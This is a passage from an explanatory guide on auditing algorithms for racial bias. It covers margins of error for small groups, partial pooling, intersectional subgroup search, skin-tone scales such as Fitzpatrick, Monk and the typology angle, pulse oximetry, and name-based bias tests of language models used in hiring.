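Dividing groups leaves even fewer cases to test when a disease is rare. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) examined 13 uncommon findings in a test set of 78,946 chest X-ray studies. The rarest appeared only 48 times, before any division by race. *meval* (2025), which presents software for comparing groups, aimed for a test set with 35 positive images for each finding in each of five race groups, but some combinations had fewer. Even with 35 images, a 30 percent false negative rate has a margin of error of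 15 percentage points.

The formula is unreliable for very small groups. If the program misses none of 10 cases, the formula gives a rate of 0 percent with no margin of error, although a program that misses 26 percent of cases would produce the same result one time in 20. Other formulas, such as the Wilson interval, work better for groups this small.

An auditor who compares many small groups will also find some bad results by chance. Suppose a program's true miss rate is 16 percent in each of 26 groups, and the auditor tests 50 cases per group. The worst group will typically show a miss rate of around 27 percent. The difference would be due to chance, and a different group would probably come last if the audit were repeated the next year.

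### Getting more from small groups

The simplest remedy is to pool several years of data. A hospital that sees 50 cases a year in one group has 300 after six years, and the margin of error falls from 13 points to 5. This works only if the program and the patients have changed little over that time. If an update halfway through cut the false negative rate from 40 to 20 percent, the pooled figure of 30 percent would describe neither version. Changes to the race question can also move people between groups, so the auditor should check each year separately before combining them.

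Partial pooling borrows information from related groups instead. A hierarchical model assumes that the detailed groups have different true rates, scattered around an average for the broad group. It estimates how widely they are scattered from the data, after allowing for chance. Each group's estimate is then a compromise between its own rate and the average, and the group's own rate gets this weight:

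spread² / (spread² + standard error²)

In the table, the average is 16 percent and the true rates have a standard deviation of 6 points. The program missed 30 percent of cases in all three groups.

| Cases | Missed | Own rate | Weight on own rate | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 90 | 30% ± 5 | 84% | 28% ± 5 |
| 50 | 15 | 30% ± 13 | 46% | 22% ± 9 |
| 10 | 3 | 30% ± 28 | 15% | 18% ± 11 |

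The model barely changes the result for the group with 300 cases, because that group has enough data of its own, but it gives little weight to a high rate based on 10 cases. Across many groups, the model's estimates are closer on average to the true rates than rates calculated separately for each group. They also make it much less likely that a group will rank last by chance.

Partial pooling can also hide real harm. If the program truly misses 30 percent of cases in the group with 50, the model's estimate will tend to be nearer 22 percent. The calculation treats the detailed groups as interchangeable before any data are seen, which is a poor assumption for a group that researchers already know to be different. Pooling Pacific Islanders with Asians in the heart study would pull the Pacific Islander figure towards that of people with much lower rates of disease. The auditor can add known differences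 to the model, and should always publish the group's own rate beside the pooled one. With only two or three detailed groups, the data provide little information about how much the groups vary, so the result depends heavily on the auditor's assumptions.

Intervals are worth reporting whichever method the auditor uses. In Yan and colleagues' study, the calibration slope for Puerto Rican patients was 0.95, close to the ideal of 1. But that estimate is based on 44 cases of disease, and its interval, 0.54 to 1.36, is wide enough to include the slope of every Asian group in the study. Without the interval, a reader could conclude that the equation works well for Puerto Ricans, when the data are too limited to show whether it does.

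### Searching many overlapping groups

An auditor can test only the groups that someone has thought to list. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that approves every Black man, every white woman and nobody else. If the four groups are the same size, it approves half of Black people, half of white people, half of men and half of women. It therefore passes separate tests by race and by gender, even though it rejects every Black woman and every white man.

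Real systems show milder versions of this. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarises later experiments in which common fairness methods often passed tests on each attribute separately but failed on combinations. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a chest X-ray model's underdiagnosis rates differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, and that gaps were larger between groups defined by a combination of attributes than between groups defined by one.

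Listing every combination soon becomes impractical. With 18 yes-or-no attributes, an auditor could define 262,144 groups by requiring some set of them. Kearns and colleagues propose training a second program to search for the group with the worst gap, using only the protected attributes. They prove that this search is as hard as a standard problem in machine learning, finding a rule that predicts noisy data slightly better than chance. No known method solves that problem quickly in every case, but ordinary learning methods often do well in practice. An auditor can directly check any group the search finds, but a search that finds nothing may have missed a group with a large gap.

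Kearns and colleagues also use the search to build fairer models. In each of many rounds, a "Learner" proposes a model, an "Auditor" finds the group that the model treats worst, and the Learner adjusts. One version provably gets close to the best fair result in a reasonable number of rounds, provided each side can solve its learning problem. A simpler version's guarantee holds only in the long run, but it worked well on a dataset about communities and crime with 18 protected attributes. The result is a random mixture of models, so two identical applicants could receive different decisions.

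The guarantee is weak for small groups. Kearns and colleagues multiply the gap between a group's rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population, and require the product to stay below a limit. If the limit is 0.01, a group that makes up half the population can differ from the overall rate by at most 2 percentage points, but a group that makes up 2 percent can differ by 50. They allow this deliberately, because no imperfect model could have equal rates for every conceivable group, including the group made up of exactly the people it got wrong.

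*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to calibration. Suppose 300 people in a protected group each have a 90 percent chance of repaying a loan and 700 have a 30 percent chance. A model could give all 1,000 the group average of 48 percent. Its scores would be calibrated for the group as a whole but far too low for the 300 likely to repay. Multicalibration requires scores to be approximately calibrated in every group on a long list, including overlapping groups and ones that do not mention race. If a simple rule can identify the 300 from the data, and the group it defines is on the list, the model can no longer give them the 48 percent average.

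The method corrects one group at a time. Suppose 1,000 Korean patients have a predicted risk of 10 percent and only 60 become ill. The program lowers their scores to 6 percent, then looks for another group whose predictions are wrong at some score level. Since groups overlap, one correction can disturb another, and the program may adjust the same people's scores several times. But each correction reduces the total squared error of the predictions, by 1.6 in this case (1,000 × 0.04²). The total cannot fall below zero, so the process must end. The final model is at least as accurate, by this measure, as the original.

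This guarantee also covers only groups above a minimum size. Adding more groups requires little extra data, but lowering the minimum size can require a great deal. In the simplest bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give, halving the minimum size multiplies the number of examples needed by 64, though they also derive better bounds. The program must also identify the members of each group, so correcting Korean patients' scores requires ethnicity as an input.

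Multicalibration does not equalise false negative rates, since even perfect probabilities can produce different rates across groups. An auditor worried about missed cases should therefore search for gaps in those rates. Both methods rely on recorded outcomes, so neither can repair a biased record. If doctors often fail to diagnose a disease in one group, for example, a multicalibrated model will underestimate how common it is in that group.

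Some researchers look for subgroups without using demographic labels. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) grouped medical images by their visual features and found larger performance gaps than a comparison by recorded categories could reveal. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used a similar method on a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. The model's false negative rate was 57 percent for White patients, 52 percent for Asian patients and 40 percent for Black patients. Across the 15 groups that the method formed, the share of patients with an enlarged heart ranged from 8 to 61 percent, compared with 10 to 24 percent across the recorded categories. Such groups can help engineers find weaknesses in a model, but they cannot replace an audit by race, because nobody knows whether the people in a group share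 anything that matters outside the image.

### The privacy of small groups

Movva and colleagues protected individual patients by leaving out diagnoses that occurred fewer than ten times in a detailed group.

LinkedIn's rules guard against people subtracting one result from another, which can also reveal a hidden row in a table. Suppose a hospital reports 1,000 cases and 160 misses for a broad group, and its published detailed groups add up to 996 cases and 158 misses. A reader can work out that the hidden group had four cases, of which the program missed two. To prevent this, the hospital has to hide a second row or add noise to the counts. Differential privacy, at a typical setting, adds noise that shifts a count by about 1.4 people. In a group of 50 cases, that changes the rate by about 3 points, which is small compared with a margin of error of 13 points. In a group of 10, it changes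 the rate by about 14 points, but that rate was already too uncertain to use.

As a group gets smaller, its published rates usually become too imprecise to use before they threaten anyone's privacy. The underlying records are a greater risk. A record that says "Guatemalan" or "Salvadoran" reveals more about a person's likely immigration history than one that says "Hispanic", and merging groups in a published report doesn't protect that record if someone steals or demands the data. Accurate results can also harm a whole group. The Boston study found alcohol abuse recorded more often for Korean patients than for other Asian patients, and requiring a minimum count before publishing a rate can't stop people from using such a finding as a stereotype.

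A hospital that already stores diagnoses has good reason to store detailed ethnicity too, because it can use the labels to find patients whom its software fails. A shop or small employer has less reason to do so, since it will rarely have enough people in any detailed group to measure a difference between groups.

### When to split, merge or report uncertainty

The auditor should first decide how large a gap would matter, then count the actual cases in each detailed group (or the actual negatives, for false positive rates) before looking at the rates. The table is based on a gap of 10 points and rates of around 30 percent, where 80 cases give a margin of error of about 10 points. If a gap of 5 points matters, the auditor needs about 320 cases.

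| True cases in the detailed group | What to publish |
|---|---|
| 80 or more | The group's own rate and its interval |
| 10 to 79 | The same, plus a partially pooled estimate; pool several years first if the system has not changed |
| Fewer than 10 | A merged row that names every group in it |

Merging larger groups is reasonable only when their rates are close and both intervals are narrow. A statistically insignificant difference is not enough. The auditor should still keep the detailed labels, so that a group with eight cases this year can have its own row once it has enough cases.

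A wide interval can still justify action. If the program missed 15 of 50 cases in a group the auditor had chosen in advance, the Wilson interval for the miss rate runs from 19 to 44 percent. That range is entirely above the comparison group's 16 percent, so the hospital should start reviewing the missed cases without waiting for 250 more.

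## Using skin tone, facial traits or ancestry in place of race

Dividing "Asian" into "Korean" and "Indian" makes the label more precise, but both new labels still describe origin, which a camera can't record. Many researchers therefore describe people by skin tone, facial traits or ancestry instead of race, especially in images. These descriptions also have measurement problems, and they suit some audits far better than others.

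### Gender Shades and the switch to skin type

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. They grouped faces by skin type because people within one racial category can look very different. A benchmark of lighter-skinned Black faces would reveal little about how well software works on darker-skinned ones. Racial categories also vary between countries and over time, and default camera settings tend to expose lighter skin better. Buolamwini and Gebru still thought race labels suitable for other kinds of data, such as records used to predict reoffending.

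"Gender Shades" used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, which the researchers merged into "lighter" and "darker".

| Share misclassified | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
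| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Buolamwini and Gebru define these error rates as one minus the positive predictive value, which for women would mean the share of faces labelled female that were male. But the paper's totals only make sense if the rates are the share of each group that the software got wrong. Microsoft's rate for darker women was 20.8 percent. That is 56 of about 271 women, or 70 percent of Microsoft's 80 or so errors. The paper reports that darker women accounted for between 61 and 72 percent of each company's errors, so this figure fits.

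The benchmark could not separate the effect of skin tone from that of other features. Buolamwini and Gebru chose countries at opposite ends of the skin-tone range for contrast, so 97 percent of the Europeans were lighter and 86 percent of the Africans were darker. To check whether poor photographs explained the gap, they looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and skin tone varied most. Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker women there and nobody else. That makes photo quality an unlikely explanation, but they acknowledge that darker skin may be associated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

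All three companies released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) repeated the test and found that their error rates for darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, did much worse, misclassifying 31.4 percent and 22.5 percent of darker women respectively. Public criticism may have pushed the named companies to improve, but the comparison cannot prove it because the companies differed in other ways too.

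Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, came closer to isolating the effect of colour. They used an image generator to lighten or darken the skin in 30,000 celebrity portraits and ran four gender classifiers on the results. Lightening it lowered the accuracy of Amazon's classifier on men from 94.8 to 90.7 percent. Darkening it lowered accuracy on women from 99.7 to 98.8 percent and raised it on men. All four classifiers showed the same pattern, so lighter skin made them more likely to label a face female.

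The effect on women was much smaller than the gaps in 2018. The software had improved since then, and celebrity portraits may be easy to classify, but skin tone may also have been only part of the original problem. The editing was also imperfect and sometimes changed the background or the direction of a person's gaze.

### From sunburn to ten shades

The six skin types in Gender Shades come from the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. Type I skin "always burns and never tans", and type VI never burns. The scale originally had four types, all for white patients, and two more for brown and black skin came later. It has three types for people seen as white and only three for everyone else.

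Fitzpatrick types also depend on more than colour. Doctors originally considered a patient's hair, eyes and history of sunburn as well as their skin, according to *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023). An annotator working from a photograph doesn't know the person's history of sunburn and can only guess the type from colour. Some dermatologists also use Fitzpatrick types to describe a patient's race or ethnicity, including up to half of those in a survey cited by Thong and colleagues.

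The sociologist Ellis Monk designed the ten-tone Monk Skin Tone scale to cover a wider range of skin tones. Annotators compare a person with ten coloured spheres, which are shaded to show how each tone varies with the light. Ten tones are a compromise between an older chart's 36 shades, which are hard to tell apart, and a six-type scale, which groups very different people together.

The Monk scale's weakness is that nobody outside the project knows how Monk chose its ten colours, according to Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*. They built an alternative from 2,517 measurements of people's faces, with ten colours spaced evenly from dark to light. In their tests, volunteers who used it chose colours closer to their measured skin colour than those who used the Monk scale did. The volunteers and the measurements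 behind the new scale came from the same laboratory's data collections, so the comparison may favour the new scale somewhat.

### Turning colour into a number

Skin tone can be measured with an instrument instead of judged by eye. Cook and colleagues pressed a handheld sensor against the skin and lit a patch of 7 square millimetres with the sensor's own lamps. The readings from the two sides of a person's face still differed by 3.5 units on average, so annotators cannot be expected to do better than that.

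The units belong to a system called CIELAB, which describes a colour with three numbers. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. For skin, a* shows how red the colour is and b* how yellow. Researchers often combine two of these into the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180 / π

Skin with L* of 60 and b* of 15 has an individual typology angle of arctan((60 − 50) / 15), or about 34 degrees. With L* of 40 and the same b*, the angle is about −34 degrees. One common rule counts angles above 28 degrees as Fitzpatrick types I to III and lower angles as types IV to VI, so it classes the first skin as light and the second as dark.

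The formula leaves out a*, so it cannot distinguish reddish skin from yellowish skin. Thong and colleagues propose reporting lightness and a hue angle, arctan(b* / a*), which is low for redder skin and high for yellower skin. The table compares the two angles for four invented skin colors.

| Skin | L* | a* | b* | Typology angle | Hue angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 60 | 10 | 15 | 34° | 56° |
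| Light and redder | 60 | 20 | 15 | 34° | 37° |
| Light and yellower | 60 | 10 | 25 | 22° | 68° |
| Dark | 40 | 10 | 15 | −34° | 56° |

The light skin and the redder one get the same typology angle despite their different colours. The yellower skin is exactly as light as both, but its angle of 22 degrees would put it among the dark types. An auditor who used only this angle could therefore mistake a difference in hue for a difference in lightness. Cook and colleagues add that fixing the reference lightness at 50 has no theoretical support.

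Measuring skin hue as well as lightness reveals gaps that lightness alone misses. Thong and colleagues found that 47 percent of the images in one popular set of celebrity faces showed light, reddish skin and only 6 percent showed dark, yellowish skin. They also gave pairs of faces to the software that Twitter used to crop photographs and recorded which face it kept. Its choices implied that it would keep a lighter face over a darker one about 61 percent of the time, and a redder face over a yellower one about 58 percent. When they made unsmiling faces redder, the share that Microsoft's software correctly classified as unsmiling fell from 81 to 70 percent.

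The evidence is weaker for software that checks whether two photographs show the same person. One model was right for 96.8 percent of pairs showing dark, yellowish skin and 92.5 percent of pairs showing dark, reddish skin. These percentages are consistent with 4 errors in 124 pairs and 12 errors in 161 pairs, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

Thong and colleagues measured apparent skin colour, meaning the colour in the photograph, which changes with the lighting. This is reasonable for testing face software, which processes only the photograph, but it would be a poor choice for skin-cancer research, where the patient's actual skin colour matters.

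### How far annotators disagree

Most image datasets have no colour measurements, so people have to judge skin tone by eye. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) published 42,313 images of 3,564 people, whose skin tones were labelled on the ten-tone Monk scale. One annotator labelled everybody, and two others independently labelled a sample of 1,000. On average, two annotators chose the same tone for 38.8 percent of people and came within one tone for 88 percent. Random guesses would match 10 percent of the time and come within one tone 28 percent.

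The researchers also report a reliability score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. The score can be this high despite the 38.8 percent figure because it counts near misses as partly correct. It also depends on how much skin tone varies in the sample, which had 100 people from each of the ten tones. The same mistakes would produce a lower score in a dataset where most people have similar skin tones.

An error of one tone matters most near a boundary between groups. Suppose an auditor has 100 people at each tone and compares tones 1 to 5 with tones 6 to 10. If a quarter of the labels are one tone too dark and a quarter are one tone too light, 25 people at tone 5 and 25 at tone 6 end up in the wrong group. Leaving out everyone labelled 5 or 6 would prevent this, but the auditor could not draw conclusions about people in the middle. Gender Shades reduced the problem by choosing countries where few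 people had intermediate skin types.

Where annotators live also affects their answers. Schumann and colleagues asked photographers in India and the United States to label the same people. For one person, the photographers in India mostly chose tones 3 to 5 and those in the United States chose tones 5 to 7. Ten photographers are too few to establish a national difference, but answers also varied by region in a larger test with annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana. Combining labels from these regions helped, with the median of 25 labels per image falling within one tone of Monk's own label for 18 of the 19 people pictured.

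Lighting can cause much larger errors. Matias and colleagues warn that a person at tone 10, the darkest, can look like tone 3 under intense light. Trained annotators who can see the whole scene can partly correct for this. In Schumann and colleagues' study, the combined labels were on average 0.78 tones from Monk's for both well-lit and badly lit photographs, although individual annotators agreed less on the badly lit ones. Schumann and colleagues recommend ten annotators per image, two from each of five regions, when the photographs may be poor, but most projects use three.

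Race can also influence how annotators assign the skin tone labels meant to replace it. Cook and colleagues measured the skin colour of eight Black and white volunteers, then had more than 1,500 people rate it from images. The raters partly corrected for differences between cameras, but the race of the person pictured affected their ratings even after the researchers accounted for measured colour. Cook and colleagues also cite an experiment by Levin and Banaji in which people's judgement of how light a grey face was depended on the race they perceived. A gap between tone groups may therefore partly reflect how annotators see race.

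Software makes the labels cheaper but not much more exact. Matias and colleagues trained a model that matched the human label for 43 percent of test images and came within one tone for 87 percent. On two outside datasets, it matched about 27 percent and came within one tone for about 70 percent. They also show that such figures can easily mislead when photographs of the same people appear in both the training and test data. With this overlap, the model's accuracy, averaged over the ten tones, was 90.5 percent. The same model's accuracy was 35.6 percent on people who weren't in the training data, because it had learned to recognise individuals instead of their skin tone.

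They then used their model to audit well-known face datasets and found few people with tones 6 to 10 in any of them, including FairFace, which its creators had balanced by race. The exact shares are doubtful because of the model's error rate on outside data, but the finding is plausible, since balancing a dataset by race does not balance its skin tones.

### Letting the data choose the groups

Because colour is continuous, any division into groups is a choice, and a standard scale may put its boundaries in unhelpful places. Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, propose searching for the boundaries that best expose unequal treatment. The auditor decides how many groups to use. A program then tries every set of boundaries on a fine grid and keeps the one that maximises the sum, over all groups, of

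share of people in the group × (group's rate − overall rate)²

With two groups, this sum equals p × (1 − p) × gap², where p is the share of people in one of them. A split that sets apart 10 percent of people with a gap of 30 percentage points scores 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3², or 0.0081. A split that sets apart 40 percent with a gap of 20 points scores 0.0096, so the program chooses it. This weighting keeps the auditor from chasing chance results in tiny groups, but it can also miss a small group that the system treats very badly.

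Shilova and colleagues tested the method on 84,602 photographs of women, using a model that predicts whether annotators called each woman attractive. They chose this task because its labels are known to be biased. The model rated women with darker skin as attractive less often. The score was 0.078 with the Fitzpatrick bands and 0.092 with six groups based on the typology angle. The square root of the score gives the typical distance between a group's rate and the overall rate, which grew only from about 28 to 30 percentage points, so the standard bands had already captured most of the inequality.

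The gain was larger when Shilova and colleagues used lightness and hue together. The model rated only one of Thong and colleagues' four groups well below average, while the new boundaries revealed two such groups. Boundaries chosen to maximise a gap will exaggerate it in the data used to choose them, so an auditor should measure the gap again on other people. Shilova and colleagues did this with a second set of photographs, where the six groups still scored higher than the Fitzpatrick bands.

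The groups also helped correct the model. Adjusting its scores separately within each Fitzpatrick band reduced a measure of dependence on skin tone from 0.126 to 0.095, and using the new groups reduced it to 0.039. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point in both cases. The correction requires knowing each user's skin tone when the model makes its prediction. A make-up app that already analyses selfies can get this information from them, but most companies would have to start collecting it.

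### Ancestry that people report themselves

Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), published in 2025, uses people's own reports of their ancestry, age and pronouns instead of guessing their background from their faces. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who consented to take part, were paid and can withdraw their images. The dataset also records features such as skin colour and hairstyle, along with details of the camera and lighting.

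Recording these features separately can help explain a gap as well as reveal it. In Sony's tests, some models were less accurate for people who use "she" and "her", and the researchers traced part of the gap to these people's more varied hairstyles. An audit that used only gender labels would have missed this explanation. The same approach could show whether a gap between ancestry groups comes from skin tone, lighting or something else, which Gender Shades could not determine.

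Ancestry describes where a person's ancestors lived, while race describes how society classifies the person. Ancestry labels are more consistent between countries, since "ancestry from South Asia" means much the same in London and Chicago, while "Asian" does not. But "ancestry from Africa" includes both Egyptians and Nigerians, whose skin and faces can differ greatly. The dataset is also too small for many fine comparisons. If it were divided equally among five continents, each would have about 400 people, slightly fewer than an auditor needs to reliably distinguish a 5 percent error rate from a 10 percent one.

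### When skin is the cause

The best test of a substitute for race is whether it describes what causes the harm. A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger and estimates blood oxygen from how much of each the blood absorbs. Melanin, the pigment that makes skin dark, also absorbs light and can distort the reading. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with blood tests. When the oximeter showed an oxygen level of 92 to 96 percent, the blood test showed a dangerously low level, under 88 percent, in nearly 12 percent of Black patients and under 4 percent of white patients.

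Some studies of pulse oximeters compared patients by race because hospital records contain race and rarely skin tone. Those comparisons were enough to show that the devices miss low oxygen more often in Black patients, but race is an imprecise substitute for skin tone. Suppose an oximeter misses low oxygen in 12 percent of people with very dark skin and 4 percent of everyone else. If only half of a hospital's Black patients have very dark skin, the miss rate for Black patients as a group would be 8 percent. Indian patients with very dark skin would face the same 12 percent risk, but the average for Asian patients would not show it.

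The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has moved towards measuring skin directly. In its 2013 guidance, the agency asked manufacturers to test oximeters on at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin, or 15 percent of the group if that was more, but it did not define "dark". In draft guidance published in January 2025, it proposed testing at least 150 participants and assessing their skin with both the Monk scale and the typology angle. This combination makes sense because recruiters can apply the Monk scale quickly by eye, while the typology angle comes from an instrument that measures the colour of the skin the light must pass through. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, and a draft does not replace existing guidance until the agency makes it final.

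A camera may lose detail in a dark face in poor light before any software analyses the image. Skin tone is therefore the right variable for testing exposure, but it is less complete for testing face recognition, which also depends on the shape of the face and on whose faces were in the training data. A face recognition system could have very different error rates for two people with the same skin tone, one from southern India and one from Ghana.

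A lender's decisions usually don't depend on how skin reflects light. An online lender never sees the applicant, and unequal treatment can come from addresses, names or family wealth that earlier discrimination reduced. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, of whom 700 are white, 200 are Black and 100 are Indian. It refuses 30 percent of Black applicants and 15 percent of everyone else. All the Indian applicants and 120 of the Black applicants have darker skin. If refusal rates within each group don't vary with skin tone, the lender refuses about 23 percent of darker-skinned applicants and 17 percent of the others, so measuring by skin tone instead of race shrinks the gap from 15 percentage points to less than 7.

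| Group | Applicants | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| White or Indian | 800 | 120 | 15% |
| Darker skin | 220 | 51 | 23.2% |
| Lighter skin | 780 | 129 | 16.5% |

An audit by skin tone would find a gap of less than 7 points instead of 15. It would group Black applicants with Indian applicants whom the lender treats like white applicants, and it would count 80 Black applicants in the better-treated group.

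Skin tone can still matter in lending when staff meet applicants. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by colour as well as by race. Schumann and colleagues cite research linking skin tone to wages, education and health within American minority groups. An audit of lending decisions made this way should compare outcomes between lighter- and darker-skinned Black applicants as well as between Black and white applicants.

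When people discriminate by sight, the skin tone they perceive matters more than the tone an instrument measures. Rejón, who studies discrimination in Mexico, points to evidence that hair, lips and gender make people see the same skin as lighter or darker. An instrument would ignore these features, but an employer may react to them. The influence of race on annotators' skin tone labels is an error when testing an oximeter, but it may therefore be part of what an auditor of face-to-face decisions wants to capture.

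| Possible cause of the gap | Description to compare |
|---|---|
| A camera exposes dark skin badly | Apparent tone in the photograph |
| A sensor shines light through the skin | Measured colour where the sensor sits |
| A face-recognition model saw few similar faces | Ancestry, facial traits and tone |
| A guard or loan officer judges by sight | Observed race and perceived tone |
| Staff or software react to a name | The race that the name suggests |
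| Addresses or wealth reflect past exclusion | Self-identified race |

### Whether race categories are a flawed premise

In *Position*, an opinion paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop relying on race categories. They object that the usual groups come from the United States and do not fit the rest of the world, especially Europe, where race categories are uncommon. They also argue that the categories erase the experiences of people of mixed race and make race look biological, which could build stereotypes into products such as hiring software.

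*Position* recommends replacing race with the traits that lead to discrimination in each setting, such as skin tone, facial features, language or nationality. Researchers would choose these traits with the affected communities and experts in the field. A bank in Germany might compare applicants by nationality and the origin of their names, and a company that sells voice software might compare accents. This could make an audit more useful, because a company can fix a problem with accents more easily than an unexplained gap between two races.

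There is some evidence that asking people uncovers groups that standard lists miss. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 fairness studies in health care. Of these, 64 percent compared patients by race or ethnicity, but only 7 percent by income and 8 percent by type of insurance. The researchers also spoke to 28 patients, doctors and developers about three AI tools at Stanford's hospitals and identified eleven groups at particular risk, most of them defined by social circumstances or illness. People were worried about these groups, but no one had measured a higher error rate for them. Mahamadou and colleagues treat the groups as additions to race, and warn that ignoring race can mask inequality.

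The main objection to dropping race is that people and institutions have excluded others because of their race itself, and not only because of a visible trait. Under the American "one-drop rule", a person with light skin and one Black great-grandparent could be legally Black. If that person's family could not get a mortgage in 1950, their descendants may have less wealth today, and nothing about their skin, face or accent would show why. Hanna and colleagues argue that race still has power as a way people sort one another, so replacing it with something similar "sidesteps the problem".

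Comparing traits one at a time can also make a large gap look small. If a hiring program marks Black applicants down slightly for each of their names, addresses and colleges, comparing applicants on any one of these traits might show a difference too small to act on. A comparison by race would show the total. Comparing combinations of traits could show it too, but each group would soon have too few people to compare.

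Switching to traits also may not avoid the legal limits on race data. Thong and colleagues note that researchers use skin tone partly because privacy rules restrict race labels. But a file that combines skin tone, language and nationality may indirectly reveal racial origin, and the GDPR's restrictions would then still apply.

Doh and colleagues' proposal is persuasive for photographs and for countries where American categories make little sense, but much weaker for American lending, housing and policing, where racial classification was part of the original harm. An auditor can use race to measure a gap and traits to look for its cause. If a gap between Black and white applicants disappears after the auditor accounts for address, the lender may still be treating Black applicants unfairly, but the auditor now knows to examine how the lender uses address.

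## Testing language and image models that are given no race label

A language model that screens job applications often receives no race field, and the people in generated pictures do not exist, so nobody can ask how they identify. A tester therefore has to add a signal of race to the input or classify the people in the output by apparent race. The result depends partly on which signal or classifier the tester chooses.

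### Labels, names and dialects

Testers give a language model two versions of a request that differ only in the signal of race, then compare the answers. The signal can be a stated label ("User is a Black male"), a name or a dialect. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared these signals in 14.8 million requests for advice about health care, salaries and the law. They also tried a fourth signal, a real person's earlier chatbot conversation placed before the request.

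They then asked the models to guess the user's race as Black, White or Unknown. The table shows how often two models guessed Black when the signal was meant to suggest a Black user.

| Signal | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5.2 | What else it conveys | How to limit this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label | 99% | 99% | That race matters to the request, which may look like a test | State a race in every version, and add a version with none |
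| Name | 5–11% | 9–36% | Class, age, education, citizenship | Use many names per group, matched on these |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | Region, class, informality | Keep the meaning the same, and add a dialect not linked to race |
| Earlier conversation | Under 2% | Under 2% | Topic, length, mood | Match the conversations by topic |

A test can understate a large bias if its signal of race is weak. Suppose a model approves people it classifies as Black 10 percentage points less often than others, but classifies only 9 to 36 percent of people with typically Black names as Black. A test using those names would find a gap of 0.9 to 3.6 points. A signal can also change a model's answers even if the model doesn't infer race from it. OLMo 2, a small open model, never classified anyone as Black based on dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models.

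Testers can suggest race more strongly by combining several signals. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, using names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive phrases to suggest six racial or ethnic groups and two genders. In a check on 504 versions, four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions as intended at least 98.5 percent of the time. They identified only 48 percent of the Native American versions and 8 percent of the White ones as intended, and for most of the rest they answered that they could not tell. Combining signals can also introduce differences other than race. Some versions listed a second language and others did not, so a gap between groups could reflect the language skill instead.

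The two versions of a test have to match in everything except the cue to race, such as the applicant's name. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) at first seemed to find that rewording their instructions turned a result against Black applicants. But the Black and white names in that part of the test had appeared on different applications. When they compared the same applications, the apparent effect shrank from 0.32 points to 0.01.

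Language models also change their answers when the prompt stays the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites tests in which six clinical models changed between 2.5 and 23.7 percent of their decisions when the tester reran the prompt. If changing a name alters 5 percent of a model's answers, the tester cannot attribute those changes to race without knowing how many answers change on a rerun. Young and Matthews reduce this variation by giving both versions of a prompt the same seed, a number that controls the model's random choices.

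### What tests with names have found

Employers have a legal reason to run such tests. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to most large American companies, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of applications for 6,006 real job postings. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name, and the model had to answer yes or no to a phone screening for each applicant. Out of 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5, released in 2023, chose only the white-named applicant in 953 and only the Black-named one in 443, and gave both applicants the same answer in the rest. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names. If names had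 no effect, chance would typically produce a difference of about 37 pairs.

Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training reversed the bias. That is plausible, but their evidence that earlier models favoured white names comes from a single model. The gap in that model is also close in size to one found among human employers. Keita and colleagues cite a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications in which distinctively Black names lowered employers' contact rate by 2.1 points.

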